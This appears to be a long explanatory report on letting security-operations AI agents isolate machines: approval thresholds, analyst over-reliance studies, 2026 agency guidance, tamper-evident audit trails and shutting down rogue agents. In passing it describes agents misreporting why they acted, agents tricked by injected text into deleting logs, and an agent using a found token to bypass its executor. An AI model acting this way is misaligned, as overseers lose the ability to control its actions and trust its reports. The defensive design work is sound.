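The case for letting agents act alone rests on speed. The FBI's *Decide Before the Warning Arrives*, a guide for organisations that run essential services, collects these times from other reports:

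| Stage of an attack | Time |
|---|---|
| From the announcement of a vulnerability to attackers scanning for it | 15 minutes |
| From the first machine to the next, on average, for criminal intruders in 2025 | 29 minutes |
| To data theft, in the fastest quarter of one firm's 2025 cases | 72 minutes |
| From first targeting to privileged access, in some intrusions | Under 3 hours |

Suppose an intruder reaches the payments server at 01:50 and the alert arrives at 02:00. An agent could isolate the server by 02:02. An on-call analyst who needs 15 minutes to wake up and log in, and five more to read the evidence, would isolate it at 02:20. By then the average criminal intruder would already have moved to another machine.

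Attackers' use of AI tools is adding to this pressure. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes numerous incidents in which attackers used language models to automate parts of an intrusion. The attackers use the same techniques as before, but they can work faster and against more organisations.

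In three-quarters of the firm's cases, data theft took longer than 72 minutes, so an analyst already at work would often have been in time to stop it. Autonomy helps most at night and against attacks that spread by themselves.

Good figures for defenders' response times are scarce. *CORTEX* (2025) cites an IBM report that puts the time to identify and contain a breach at 241 days. That includes the time before anyone noticed the breach, so comparing it with 29 minutes would be misleading. An agent that isolates machines faster can shorten only the time after the alert.

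### When the response is the outage

The argument for requiring approval is that a wrong containment action can disrupt a company much as an attack would. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) quotes a SOC manager whose language model kept flagging the company's nightly backups. Large encrypted transfers at night looked like data theft, and the model had no information that the company had scheduled them. If the model had been able to isolate machines, it might have interrupted the backups every night.

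Two analysts in the same study disagreed about automatic responses. One considered them too risky, while the other thought delay was the greater risk, because if an account is locked by mistake, "the admin can unlock it the next day". That is a good argument for automatically locking most employees' accounts, but not the account that runs the payment software.

### A threshold for acting

A simple rule can take both risks into account. Let *p* be the probability that the attack is real, *L* the extra loss from waiting for a person if it is, and *C* the cost of acting if it isn't:

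| | Real attack | Harmless program |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 0 | *C* |
| Wait for a person | *L* | 0 |

Isolating a server also costs money when the attack is real, but the analyst would isolate it anyway after the wait, so that cost is roughly the same either way. The rule also ignores the few minutes an analyst spends on a harmless alert.

The average cost of acting is (1 − *p*)*C*, and the average cost of waiting is *pL*. The agent should act when waiting costs more:

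*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

With some invented figures, the two machines have very different thresholds:

| | Office laptop | Payments server |
|---|---|---|
| *C*, cost of a wrong isolation | $500 | $200,000 |
| *L*, loss from waiting | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Act when *p* exceeds | 500 / 50,500 ≈ 1% | 200,000 / 300,000 ≈ 67% |

If the same alert appears on a laptop and a server and has a 30% chance of being real, the agent should isolate the laptop and ask a person about the server.

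*L* depends on how long the person takes to respond. Suppose the $100,000 loss assumes an hour's wait and builds up at a constant rate. If an analyst can answer in six minutes, *L* falls to $10,000 and the server's threshold rises to about 95%. A company with analysts on duty all night therefore has less reason to let an agent act alone at night than one whose analysts work only during the day.

A smaller action can lower the threshold. Suppose blocking only the suspicious address would cost $5,000 if the program turned out to be harmless, and would prevent half of the $100,000 loss if the attack were real. The threshold would then be 5,000 / 55,000, or about 9%. If the probability of a real attack is 30%, the agent should block the address without waiting and ask a person about isolating the server.

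### Where the rule goes wrong

The hardest number to estimate is *p*. *SIR-Bench* (2026) tested an incident-response agent on 794 cases. The agent recognised 97.1% of the attacks but also flagged 85 of the 319 harmless cases, so 84% of the cases it flagged were real, which is above both thresholds. If only ten in 10,000 alerts were real, as in the earlier base-rate example, the same error rates would mean that about 0.4% of flagged alerts were real, which is below both. An agent that took its *p* from the benchmark would then isolate both the laptop and the payments server when it should isolate neither.

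Error rates also vary with the type of alert. The agent in *SIR-Bench* correctly cleared 83% of harmless misconfiguration cases but only 61% of harmless cases that looked like password guessing. A SOC should therefore use its own past cases to estimate *p* separately for each type of alert.

An agent that is uncertain about *p* can still apply the rule by using the average. If the probability is equally likely to be 20% or 90%, the average is 55%, which is too low for isolating the server. But a quick search of the change records might show which figure is right. The rule as written compares only acting and waiting, so it leaves out the option of gathering evidence for ten more seconds, which can be better than either.

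Errors in the cost estimates matter more for the server than for the laptop. If the true value of *C* is twice the estimate, the laptop's threshold rises from 1% to 2%, which leaves most decisions the same, while the server's rises from 67% to 80%. If *C* is half the estimate, the server's threshold falls to 50%.

The rule also treats each alert separately, although mistakes can cost more when they happen together. At a threshold of 1%, the agent may isolate up to 99 harmless laptops for each compromised one. That could be worthwhile if the mistakes are spread over a year. But suppose the company installs a new backup tool on 1,000 laptops in one morning and the agent isolates them all. At $500 each, the estimated loss is $500,000, but a company where nobody can work might lose $5 million. The true cost is then $5,000 per laptop, and the threshold should have been about 9%. A cap on isolations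 per hour limits this kind of loss.

### Three ways to give approval

A person can approve an action before it happens, approve a type of action in advance, or review the action afterwards:

| Form | When a person decides | Main weakness | A suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | After the alert | The attack continues during the wait, and busy approvers may stop reading | Isolating the payments server |
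| Advance authorisation | Before any alert, for named cases | The conditions may fit a case that nobody foresaw | Isolating an office laptop for an hour |
| Action followed by review | After the action | Some harm has already happened, and staff may skip the review | Quarantining a suspicious email attachment |

Authorising actions in advance lets people estimate *C* and *L* calmly and consult whoever runs the service. The FBI recommends a written list of the protections that act automatically, those that the on-call responder may use without further approval, and the conditions for taking a service offline. The person with authority over an essential service decides on any action that could interrupt it, and needs a deputy who can decide if they don't answer.

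The FBI also recommends testing the arrangement. In a successful test, an automatic protection takes effect and notifies someone, and the person responsible for reversing it then does so. The service owner repeats an everyday task, such as paying a bill, to confirm that customers can still use the service.

The wording of the conditions determines how much authority the agent has. Ordinary software can check the condition in "Isolate a workstation if its endpoint sensor detects known ransomware", but "Isolate a workstation if an attack seems likely" leaves most of the decision to the model. The second rule may still be reasonable for a laptop, but the company should recognise that it is trusting the agent's judgement.

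Reviewing an action afterward works only if the reviewer can still prevent most of the harm. If a laptop is isolated just before a weekend, an analyst who checks it within ten minutes can limit the owner's lost time, but by Monday the owner has already been without it for two days. The executor should therefore notify a person as soon as it acts, even when it doesn't need their permission.

### What SOC staff think

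Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026: seven analysts, nine security engineers, three people who test defences by attacking them, and six managers or security chiefs. Each person sketched an ideal workflow that used a language model, then argued against it. They also rated five risks the researchers had chosen.

Most of the security staff wanted the model to assist, with a person checking its output before it took effect. Managers stressed the value of automation, partly because of the number of alerts, while analysts stressed manual checks. One security chief at a company with more than 150,000 employees had already automated part of incident response, including sorting alerts about accounts that sign in from two distant places within an impossibly short time.

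Almost all the interviewees gave over-reliance the highest risk rating. They feared that analysts would trust a wrong answer and miss an attack, and a few admitted that they did not always check the model's output. One manager described how a team starts to skip reviews because the tool has worked well so far, and the model gradually makes more of the decisions without anyone noticing.

A majority also thought that models should lean towards false positives. That makes sense when a person checks each warning, because a false alarm wastes only a few minutes. It is bad advice for an agent that can isolate the payments server by itself, because each false alarm could halt sales. A model tuned to warn people may need retuning before it is allowed to act without them.

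The study is good evidence of what practitioners worry about, but it didn't measure how often those problems occur. The interviewees were volunteers with experience of language models, mostly from Western Europe. The discussion focused on general-purpose chatbots, so some complaints may not apply to agents built for a SOC.

### Did analysts miss three times as many attacks?

Antipov (2026), *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск*, an article on a Russian security site, reports that analysts who received a "safe" verdict from an AI missed three times as many attacks as analysts working without it. The figures match those in Bono (2025), *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, a Microsoft study of one of its own products, so the claim almost certainly comes from that study.

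Bono randomly assigned 167 professional analysts to three groups. Each analyst judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious:

| Group | Analysts | Order of the emails | Saw the agent's verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 52 | Random | No |
| Blind | 59 | Emails the agent called malicious came first | No |
| Aware | 56 | Emails the agent called malicious came first | Yes |

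The agent had judged all 93 emails in the original collection correctly, so Bono planted mistakes. Each analyst's queue contained one malicious email labelled "not malicious" and one harmless email labelled "malicious", with false but plausible reasons. Bono told the aware group that 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct. Analysts earned more for being fast and accurate, and correctly identifying a malicious email was worth four times as much as correctly identifying a harmless one.

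| Planted mistake | Aware group got it wrong | Control group got it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious email labelled "not malicious" | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless email labelled "malicious" | 54% | 48% |

The claim comes from the first row, where 46% is 2.7 times 17%. Each analyst saw only one such email, so these percentages represent about 26 mistakes among 56 people and nine among 52. The difference is still unlikely to be due to chance. Part of it could come from the order of the emails, because the aware group saw the mislabelled attack after all the emails the agent had called malicious.

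The claim applies only to attacks that the agent had wrongly cleared. It doesn't mean that analysts with AI miss three times as many attacks overall. Bono estimates that analysts with AI would find 88% of attacks if they had the agent's real verdicts and reviewed only the emails it called malicious, compared with 79% for the control group. If the agent were right only 80% of the time, the two groups would find about the same share.

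Bono concludes that analysts did not simply accept the agent's "malicious" verdicts, since the difference in the second row is small and not statistically significant. But with about 50 answers per group, the test could easily have missed a real difference of 10 or 15 percentage points. For containment, the 54% may matter more than the difference, because a request to isolate a healthy server is also a false "malicious" verdict, and these analysts accepted more than half of those. Similar analysts reviewing containment requests might stop fewer than half of the agent's mistakes, although a server's change records could make those mistakes easier to spot than a mislabelled email.

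Bono recommends that people stop reviewing emails the agent has cleared, because they usually agree with the agent. That saves time but removes the last check on missed attacks. A SOC could instead give analysts a random sample of the cleared emails without showing them the verdict. The control group, which saw no verdicts, caught 83% of the attacks that the planted labels marked as safe.

### Automation bias and approval fatigue

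The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. This bias causes two kinds of error, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls errors of commission and omission. For an analyst, approving a mistaken request to isolate the payments server is an error of commission, while ignoring a real intruder because the agent did not flag it is an error of omission.

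The size of automation bias varies widely. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. The evidence for it was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs than when paid online participants judged something they knew little about. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that cadets at West Point, the US military academy, were less likely than the general public to follow an AI's wrong advice on an easy identification task.

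In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts examined tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. Wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement in 38 of 560 cases, or about 7%, while correct advice led them to fix a mistake in 29. Time pressure did not make them follow wrong advice more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

Evidence from a working SOC is more encouraging. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), analysts contradicted an AI companion on seven tickets, each time closing as harmless an alert the companion had called malicious. The companion was clearly wrong in one of them, because it had treated a link in the alert's reference notes, about a known malicious program, as evidence from the machine itself. These analysts were willing to overrule a warning, but the disagreements don't show whether they would also have questioned a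 wrong "harmless" verdict, which is where Bono's analysts did worst.

Requiring approval can also lead to approval fatigue, in which an approver who receives many requests, nearly all of them correct, gradually stops reading them. Practitioners in Thurner and colleagues' study named time pressure, exhaustion and growing familiarity among the causes of over-reliance. They also thought people feel less responsible for a decision they share with an AI.

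Approval requests can pile up quickly. In Koutidis and colleagues' live test, one simulated attack led to 36 correct address blocks. Bono's control group took about two minutes per email, assuming the times the paper gives in seconds are actually minutes, since nobody could examine 25 emails in under a minute. At that pace, 36 approvals would take more than an hour. After accepting 36 correct requests in a row, an analyst might accept a wrong one.

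The SOC can reduce fatigue by asking less often. The executor could group the 36 blocks into one request, and the SOC could authorise the low-impact, reversible ones in advance. People would then have more time to review the few actions that could stop the shop.

### What an approver needs to see

An approver who sees only "Isolate payments-01? Yes / No" can do little except trust the agent. A request they could judge might look like this:

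```text
ACTION        Isolate payments-01 for 60 minutes
EFFECT        The shop stops taking payments (about 50 a minute)
FOR           Unknown program contacted a new address   [open record]
              Admin login from a country with no staff  [open record]
AGAINST       The program is signed by a backup vendor  [open record]
NOT CHECKED   Change records: the search returned nothing
SMALLER STEP  Block only the new address
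TO UNDO       Release host. Failed payments are lost
IF NO REPLY   At 02:10, block the address and call the service owner
```

The "not checked" line matters because agents often work from incomplete evidence. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) examined five existing approaches on 225 real attacks. Depending on the approach, 97 to 208 of the investigations received at least one empty search result. An empty result could mean that nothing happened, that the agent searched the wrong place, or that the logs never arrived. The approver needs to know which searches came back empty before treating a lack of results as evidence.

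Each claim should link to the original record, since an agent can invent a claim. The companion in *It is Not Yet Another Tool* once named a suspicious web address that was not in the alert or any tool result. The executor could catch this kind of error by checking that every address in the request appears in a record.

A longer explanation from the model may not help. *Trusting the Tool* reviews research which found that explanations can increase over-reliance, and that they reduce it only when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A link that an analyst can check in ten seconds is therefore more useful than a long, persuasive explanation.

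Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance on it. For the payments server, the screen could show the evidence first, ask the analyst whether it looks like an attack, and then show the agent's request. This takes longer, so it suits the few actions where a mistake would do serious damage.

The approver must also be able to judge the request. Some of Thurner and colleagues' interviewees argued that only experts can reliably spot a model's errors, yet SOCs often hope these tools will help their least experienced staff. A junior analyst on the night shift may not recognise a disguised attack or know what an hour offline would cost the shop. The service owner knows the cost but may not understand the evidence, so isolating the payments server may need approval from both.

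### Do the 2026 guidelines conflict?

Six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States released *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026). The guidance, published in full by the Australian agency, ASD's ACSC, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to require human approval before any high-impact action. It also says that the people who design or run the system, rather than the agent, should decide when approval is necessary. Tane's design for on-call agents would not meet that standard because the agent decides when to call a person.

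The guidance ends by advising organisations to prioritise "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". "Risk containment" here means limiting the harm an agent can do, not containing an attacker.

Seven months later, a CISA alert told organisations to "designate authorized users to perform preapproved and tested containment actions during an incident". It did not mention letting AI agents carry out those actions. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) dates the alert to 30 November. On 3 December, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) described the agency as urging "advance authorization", which appeared to be the opposite of the earlier advice but went further than the alert did.

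The two documents are therefore compatible. The May guidance, which CISA helped to write, limits what agents may do without people. In the alert, CISA asks organisations to choose in advance which people may act and what they may do. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, reports that in October, between the two publications, CISA, the NSA and the US standards institute NIST listed ten voluntary practices for handling incidents caused by rogue agents.

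The FBI's guide comes closer to conflicting with the May guidance. It recommends identifying containment actions, including isolating affected systems, that can run automatically "when predefined conditions are met". But it leaves any action that could interrupt an essential service to the person in charge of that service, so it is still consistent with the May guidance on the payments server.

The laptop case is less clear. A fixed rule that isolates a laptop for an hour when its sensor detects known ransomware seems to satisfy all three documents, since people chose the action and its conditions beforehand. If a language model decides whether the evidence amounts to an attack, the FBI's conditions are no longer fully predefined. The May guidance might still allow it if isolating one laptop counts as low-risk, but it doesn't say whether it does or give a test for deciding.

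## What must be logged so that an action can be explained and undone?

At 02:10 the online shop's on-call engineer finds the payments server offline. An investigator then has to establish what the agent saw and requested, whose authority it used, what the executor ran and what changed on the server. The audit trail, a protected record of all this, should let the investigator do so without asking the model.

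### One record for one isolation

This record covers the isolation from the earlier examples, with the hashes shortened:

```json
{
  "record_id": "aud-20418",
  "recorded_at": "2026-12-05T02:07:32Z",
  "trace_id": "5f0c9e1b7a3d42688e14c0b7d95a2f36",
  "action_id": "act-7731",
  "agent": {
    "id": "soc-triage-02",
    "model": "example-model-2026-11-09",
    "prompt_version": "34"
  },
  "schema": { "tool": "isolate_host", "version": "7", "sha256": "1c7e..." },
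  "sources": [
    { "id": "alert-55120", "origin": "endpoint sensor", "sha256": "9b04..." },
    { "id": "search-3", "origin": "login logs", "sha256": "e2d8..." },
    { "id": "search-4", "origin": "change records", "results": 0, "sha256": "4a91..." }
  ],
  "arguments": {
    "host_id": "7b1e4c52-9d0a-4f36-8a57-2c9be0f1d643",
    "isolation_type": "full",
    "duration_minutes": 60
  },
  "stated_reason": "Unknown program and unusual administrator login",
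  "policy": { "version": "12", "rule": "card payments", "decision": "ask_person" },
  "approval": { "id": "apr-902", "by": "analyst-14", "at": "2026-12-05T02:06:08Z", "times_used": 1 },
  "executed": {
    "system": "Defender",
    "credential": "soc-executor",
    "machine_action": "c41d7a90-52be-4e0b-9f13-86a0d27be5f4"
  },
  "before": { "network": "connected", "observed_at": "2026-12-05T02:06:10Z" },
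  "after": { "network": "isolated", "observed_at": "2026-12-05T02:07:31Z" },
  "reversal": { "tool": "release_host", "due_at": "2026-12-05T03:06:12Z" },
  "previous_hash": "77af..."
}
```

| Question | Fields | An error they could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent see? | `sources` | The search of the change records found nothing because someone had filed the backup tool under another server |
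| What did it request? | `schema`, `arguments` | The agent copied the wrong machine's ID |
| Whose authority did it use? | `policy`, `approval`, `credential` | The executor reused an old approval |
| What did the executor run? | `executed` | The executor translated "selective" into full isolation |
| What changed? | `before`, `after` | The server was already offline when the agent acted |

The hashes in `sources` should be computed from the text the model received. If software first shortened a log or replaced a username with a label, a hash of the original log would not match what the model received. The text can't be recovered from a hash, so the executor also has to store a copy elsewhere.

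The `before` field records the state that an undo should restore. If an analyst had already put the server under selective isolation at 01:55, a full release would undo the analyst's action as well as the agent's.

The executor should write a shorter entry before it sends the order. Otherwise, a crash between the order and the record would leave the server offline with nothing in the audit trail to explain why. The executor should never edit an entry after writing it. When someone releases the server, the release gets its own record with the same action ID.

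### Why the executor writes the record

The model has no access to some of these fields, such as which credential the executor used or whether the server really went offline, and it could get the others wrong. Shah and Kathrotia assume that a model "may misreport what it read or why it acted", so they assign the logging to the harness, which is all the code that runs between model calls, including the executor.

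The agent must not be able to alter the records. An agent told to free up disk space might delete them by mistake, or an attacker might write text that tricks it into deleting them. The executor should send the records to a separate store where the agent has no write access. Microsoft recommends keeping evidence from cloud incidents in immutable storage, which blocks changes and deletions.

Hash chaining makes tampering visible. Each record includes the hash of the one before it:

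*hᵢ* = *H*(*rᵢ*, *hᵢ₋₁*)

Here *rᵢ* is the content of record *i*, *H* is the hash function and *hᵢ* is the resulting hash. If someone changes record 5, its hash no longer matches the one in record 6. But a person who can rewrite the whole store can recalculate every later hash, and deleting the newest records leaves no mismatch. The SOC should therefore regularly copy the latest hash to a system run by different people. Shah and Kathrotia's Agent Flight Recorder can publish such hashes on a public ledger. In simulated workloads, it detected edited, deleted and reordered records.

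A hash chain can't show that a record was true when the executor wrote it, so a compromised executor could write false records with valid hashes. Shah and Kathrotia also leave two problems open. An attacker may steer the agent into acting through an unlogged channel, or may flood the log with events.

### A stated reason is not a cause

The `stated_reason` field helps an investigator decide what to check first, in this case a login and an unknown program. Software can check part of the reason by looking for both records among the sources. If the model had never received the login record, the stated reason would be false.

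Even if the model received the login data, the login may not have affected its decision. The reason a model gives can be plausible and still differ from what led to the request, as can the confessions of Replit's and PocketOS's agents.

A replay gives better evidence. Suppose an investigator restores the saved context and runs the same model twenty times, and it requests isolation 18 times. The investigator then removes the login record and runs it twenty more times:

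- If the model now requests isolation twice, the login probably made a large difference.
- If it still requests isolation 18 times, the login wasn't necessary, whatever the model said.

The second result doesn't prove that the login was irrelevant. The login and the unknown program might each have been enough to trigger the isolation, so the investigator should also replay the decision without the program's record, and then without both records. Replays should use a simulated executor, since a real one would isolate the server again. They also need the exact model version, which the provider may have withdrawn by the time anyone investigates.

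### Following one request across systems

Four or five systems may log the same isolation, each under its own identifier. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting measurements from software, links them into a trace. A trace consists of spans, each of which records one piece of work, when it started and ended, and which span it belongs to:

```text
Agent run for alert-55120
├─ Model call: chooses isolate_host
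└─ Tool call: isolate_host
   └─ MCP server: checks the policy and waits for approval
      └─ Request to Defender
```

For this to work, each system has to pass the trace's identifier to the next. The identifier travels in a short string called `traceparent`:

```text
00-5f0c9e1b7a3d42688e14c0b7d95a2f36-b91d6e20c4f7a853-01
```

The string's four parts are the format version, the trace ID, the ID of the span that made the request, and a flag showing whether the caller is recording the trace. In MCP, the client can put the string in `_meta`, the request's metadata field. If Defender doesn't pass the string on, the action ID in the isolation order's comment maintains the link.

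Actions need audit records even if they are also traced. To save money, many companies keep only a sample of their traces, perhaps one in a hundred, so the trace of an action such as isolating the payments server could be discarded. A trace ID also doesn't prove who sent a request, because any caller can copy one.

Shared action or trace IDs matter more since the Model Context Protocol (MCP) dropped sessions in July 2026, because a server can no longer group an agent's requests by session ID. Each request now carries the client's name and version, but the client reports these itself, so an investigator should rely on the credential instead. A server may also pause a call to ask for confirmation. The client then resends the call with the answer, and MCP requires a new request ID. Without a shared action or trace ID, one approved isolation could look like two separate requests.

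The July version also deprecated MCP's own logging feature, which lets a server send the client messages such as warnings and errors, with the client setting the minimum severity. According to the Model Context Protocol release post, the feature will keep working for at least twelve months, but new software shouldn't adopt it.

The change has little effect on auditing in a SOC, since the feature was meant for diagnosing faults and the server decided what to report. A SOC that used it to collect records will need another route, such as OpenTelemetry or a direct connection from the MCP server to the SIEM system. MCP still recommends that clients log tool usage for audit, but it leaves the format, storage period and tamper protection to whoever builds the system. According to TechInformed, government guidance on agents also says that people should be able to read tool-use logs.

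### What to record when state moves

A log of tool calls can show that the agent isolated the payments server, but not that it did so because of a note it saved on Monday. Shah and Kathrotia therefore recommend a record whenever information moves between the model's context, the transcript of the run, the agent's long-term memory and the outside world. They identify eight such transfers:

| Transfer | Example in a SOC | What to record |
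|---|---|---|
| Observation | The agent reads a failed login | Source, trust level and hash of the text |
| Context assembly | The harness loads instructions, tool schemas and saved notes | A hash of each |
| Compaction | The harness replaces older text with a summary | Which IDs and restrictions survived, and a link to the full text |
| Memory write | The agent saves a note about the payments server | The note's sources and how far to trust it |
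| Consolidation | The harness merges several notes | Which notes it merged or withdrew |
| Action | The agent isolates the server | Arguments, approval, and how often the executor has used that approval |
| Rollback | Staff return the agent to an earlier state | Which saved copies they restored, and which effects remain |
| Delegation | The agent gives a suspicious file to a second agent | The task, the powers passed on and the result |

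It is easy to forget to log compaction, in which the harness summarises the conversation to save space. Suppose an analyst tells the agent at midnight not to isolate the payments server before 06:00, and a summary made two hours later omits the restriction. The agent then requests isolation without any sign that it is disobeying. In one test that Shah and Kathrotia cite, summaries kept an average of only 17% of users' restrictions. A record of the restrictions before and after each summary would show the loss, and software could use the record to restore missing restrictions to the summary before the agent continues.

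The count of how often an approval has been used helps detect repeated actions. If an analyst approves one isolation of a server and the agent crashes after carrying it out, the agent may resume, obtain a new single-use token under the same approval and isolate the server again. Both tokens are valid, so only a count kept outside the agent's context reveals the repeat.

Shah and Kathrotia tested their records on 240 simulated runs. Half were normal, and the other half contained planted faults such as a lost restriction, a reused approval or a false source:

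| What the log contains | Faulty runs detected | Normal runs wrongly flagged | Faults traced to the right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry spans for AI systems | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| All transfers, checked by fixed rules | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| All transfers, with some checks by a model | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The most useful fields were those linking each piece of text to its sources. Without them, the share of faults traced to the right step fell from 98.3% to 48.3%.

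The system would probably score lower on real incidents, because Shah and Kathrotia planted the kinds of fault their records were designed to reveal and didn't test it on live operations. They also can't rule out occasional false alarms, since they had only 120 normal runs. The comparison is still good evidence that a log of tool calls misses faults that begin elsewhere.

### Storage and secrets

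Shah and Kathrotia's records averaged 524 bytes, and most took less than a tenth of a millisecond to write. If a SOC's agent handles 10,000 alerts a day with 50 transfers each, the records take up about 260 megabytes a day, or 96 gigabytes a year. The text the model reads would take far more space, at 800 kilobytes per alert, or eight gigabytes a day and about three terabytes a year.

Most companies could afford to keep the full text of every run. An incident response advisory summarised by Security Magazine recommends keeping critical logs for at least a year, partly because investigators often find that nobody preserved them. A SOC that needs to save space can store each source once and refer to it by its hash, or keep the full text only for runs that led to an action or closed an alert. The second option makes it harder to investigate an attack that the agent never flagged. The SOC also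 has to keep the text behind a saved note for as long as it keeps the note, or investigators won't be able to trace where the note came from.

Keeping secrets out of the logs is harder than managing the cost of logging. Command lines can contain passwords, tool results can contain access tokens, and people sometimes type a password into the username field. If the audit trail copies all of these, an intruder can find them in one place.

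Shah and Kathrotia propose splitting the record. The main log holds identifiers and hashes, and a second store, with encryption or tighter access, holds the full text. For sensitive identifiers they recommend keyed hashes, which nobody can calculate without a secret key. An ordinary hash would protect an employee's username poorly, because an intruder could hash every name in the staff directory and look for a match. For a command line, the executor could replace just the password with a keyed hash and leave the rest readable. An investigator could then see, for example, that the command ran a backup tool, and could check whether the same password appeared elsewhere.

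If a privacy rule requires the company to erase an employee's data, this split also lets staff delete the text from the second store without breaking the hash chain.

Secrets can leak from other logs too. An MCP server can have selected arguments copied into web headers for gateways to read, and the gateways may log them. The standard advises against copying passwords, tokens or personal data this way.

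### Saving memory before ending a process

Because ending the strange program would destroy the evidence in its memory, investigators usually collect the shortest-lived evidence first.

Some of it takes almost no time. The endpoint sensor can save the program's command line, its parent process and its open connections in well under a second. Copying memory takes longer. Suppose the sensor can copy 200 megabytes a second, and an attack on the server costs $100,000 an hour, as in the earlier example:

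| What the sensor copies | Size | Time | Loss if the attack continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The strange program's memory | 2 GB | 10 seconds | About $280 |
| The whole server's memory | 64 GB | 5 minutes 20 seconds | About $8,900 |

Given these figures, copying the program's memory is nearly always worthwhile, but copying the whole server's memory may not be. Pausing the program through the sensor often makes this choice unnecessary, because it stops the program from running but keeps its memory intact. Any copy may contain card numbers and needs the same protection as other secrets.

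Stopping a program matters more than preserving evidence when the program is destroying something that nobody can replace. If the sensor can't pause a program that is encrypting files or wiping disks, it should end the program at once. Staff should list these exceptions in advance. The executor can then make a copy before every `terminate_process` order unless the sensor detects a listed threat, such as known ransomware.

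The advisory that Security Magazine summarises also warns against acting too early because an intruder who notices the response may change tactics. This is a real risk when a patient intruder has several ways back in, and an agent that blocks the first suspicious address within two minutes could make the other routes harder to find. The risk is a weaker reason to wait when the intruder is already copying card numbers.

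### The October 2026 practices

In October, three US agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published ten practices in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). The document is mainly for companies that train or test highly capable agents, but says the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy them. It uses the term "super intelligence", or SI, which *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes as the US government's preferred term for AI.

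The document defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the limits its operator set. If the agent followed an attacker's instructions, the action counts as instructed, so prompt injection is not treated as the primary cause of a control incident. Slides by two NIST staff, Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, draw a related line between attacks on an AI system and harm from its misuse or malfunction. The same offline server could therefore fall into different categories:

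| Why the agent isolated the server | Control incident? | Raunak and Cihon's category |
|---|---|---|
| It mistook the backup tool for an intruder, but stayed within its permissions | Probably not | Malfunction |
| It followed an attacker's text in a log | No | Attack on the AI system |
| The executor refused, and it used a token it had found elsewhere | Yes | Malfunction |

An investigator can't distinguish the first two cases without a record of what the model read.

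The ten practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. The two response practices are to collect and analyse evidence, and to shut down the unwanted activity. Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, summarises them as collecting evidence first and "then" shutting down the activity, but the document itself doesn't require that order. It says organisations should apply the practices continuously throughout an incident. It would be a mistake to wait for complete evidence while an agent isolates one server after another.

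Preparation includes building a way to block, contain or terminate an agent quickly, writing a policy that is enforced automatically in defined scenarios, and running drills. The agencies also list managing credentials and keeping known good versions to restore. More detailed standards may follow, as NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists evidence collection and an update to its main incident response guide as future work.

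### Stopping the agent and restoring systems

The conflict between evidence and speed also applies to the agent itself. If its context exists only in the memory of a running program, ending that program destroys the best record of what it was doing. It is better to remove the agent's power first:

1. The executor refuses all new calls from the agent and cancels any orders that haven't taken effect.
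2. Staff revoke the agent's credentials, including any it passed to other agents.
3. The harness saves the context, the agent's notes and any unfinished calls, then ends the run.
4. Staff review the agent's actions and reverse those that were wrong.
5. Staff remove false notes, issue new credentials and restart the agent from a known good version.

Step 2 is difficult without an inventory. Saul (2026), who manages an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, recommends listing an AI system's roles, API keys, service accounts and delegation tokens before an incident. Revocation may also take time to work. Some systems accept a token until it expires without checking whether it has been revoked, so a one-hour token issued at 02:05 could still work at 03:00. In the meantime, blocking the agent at the executor stops only the calls that pass through it. An agent that found another token could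 bypass the executor, as in the last row of the table above.

In step 4, staff should reverse only the mistaken actions. If the agent isolated twelve machines and eleven had intruders on them, releasing all twelve would reconnect the eleven compromised ones. For each mistaken action, software can compare the machine's current state with the `after` field and run the reversal if they match. If they differ, someone has changed the machine since, and a person should decide what to do.

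The October practices include verifying and strengthening containment before the restart, and mapping and restricting places where an agent could leave something that persists. In a SOC, those places might include saved notes, scheduled jobs and messages to other agents.

Johnson reports that the agencies want executives involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, once they know the risks. For a SOC agent, the head of the SOC and the owner of the payment service might fill that role. They could have staff replay the incident against the repaired system, with the executor in preview mode, and restore the agent's power to isolate machines only if the executor now rejects the mistaken request.
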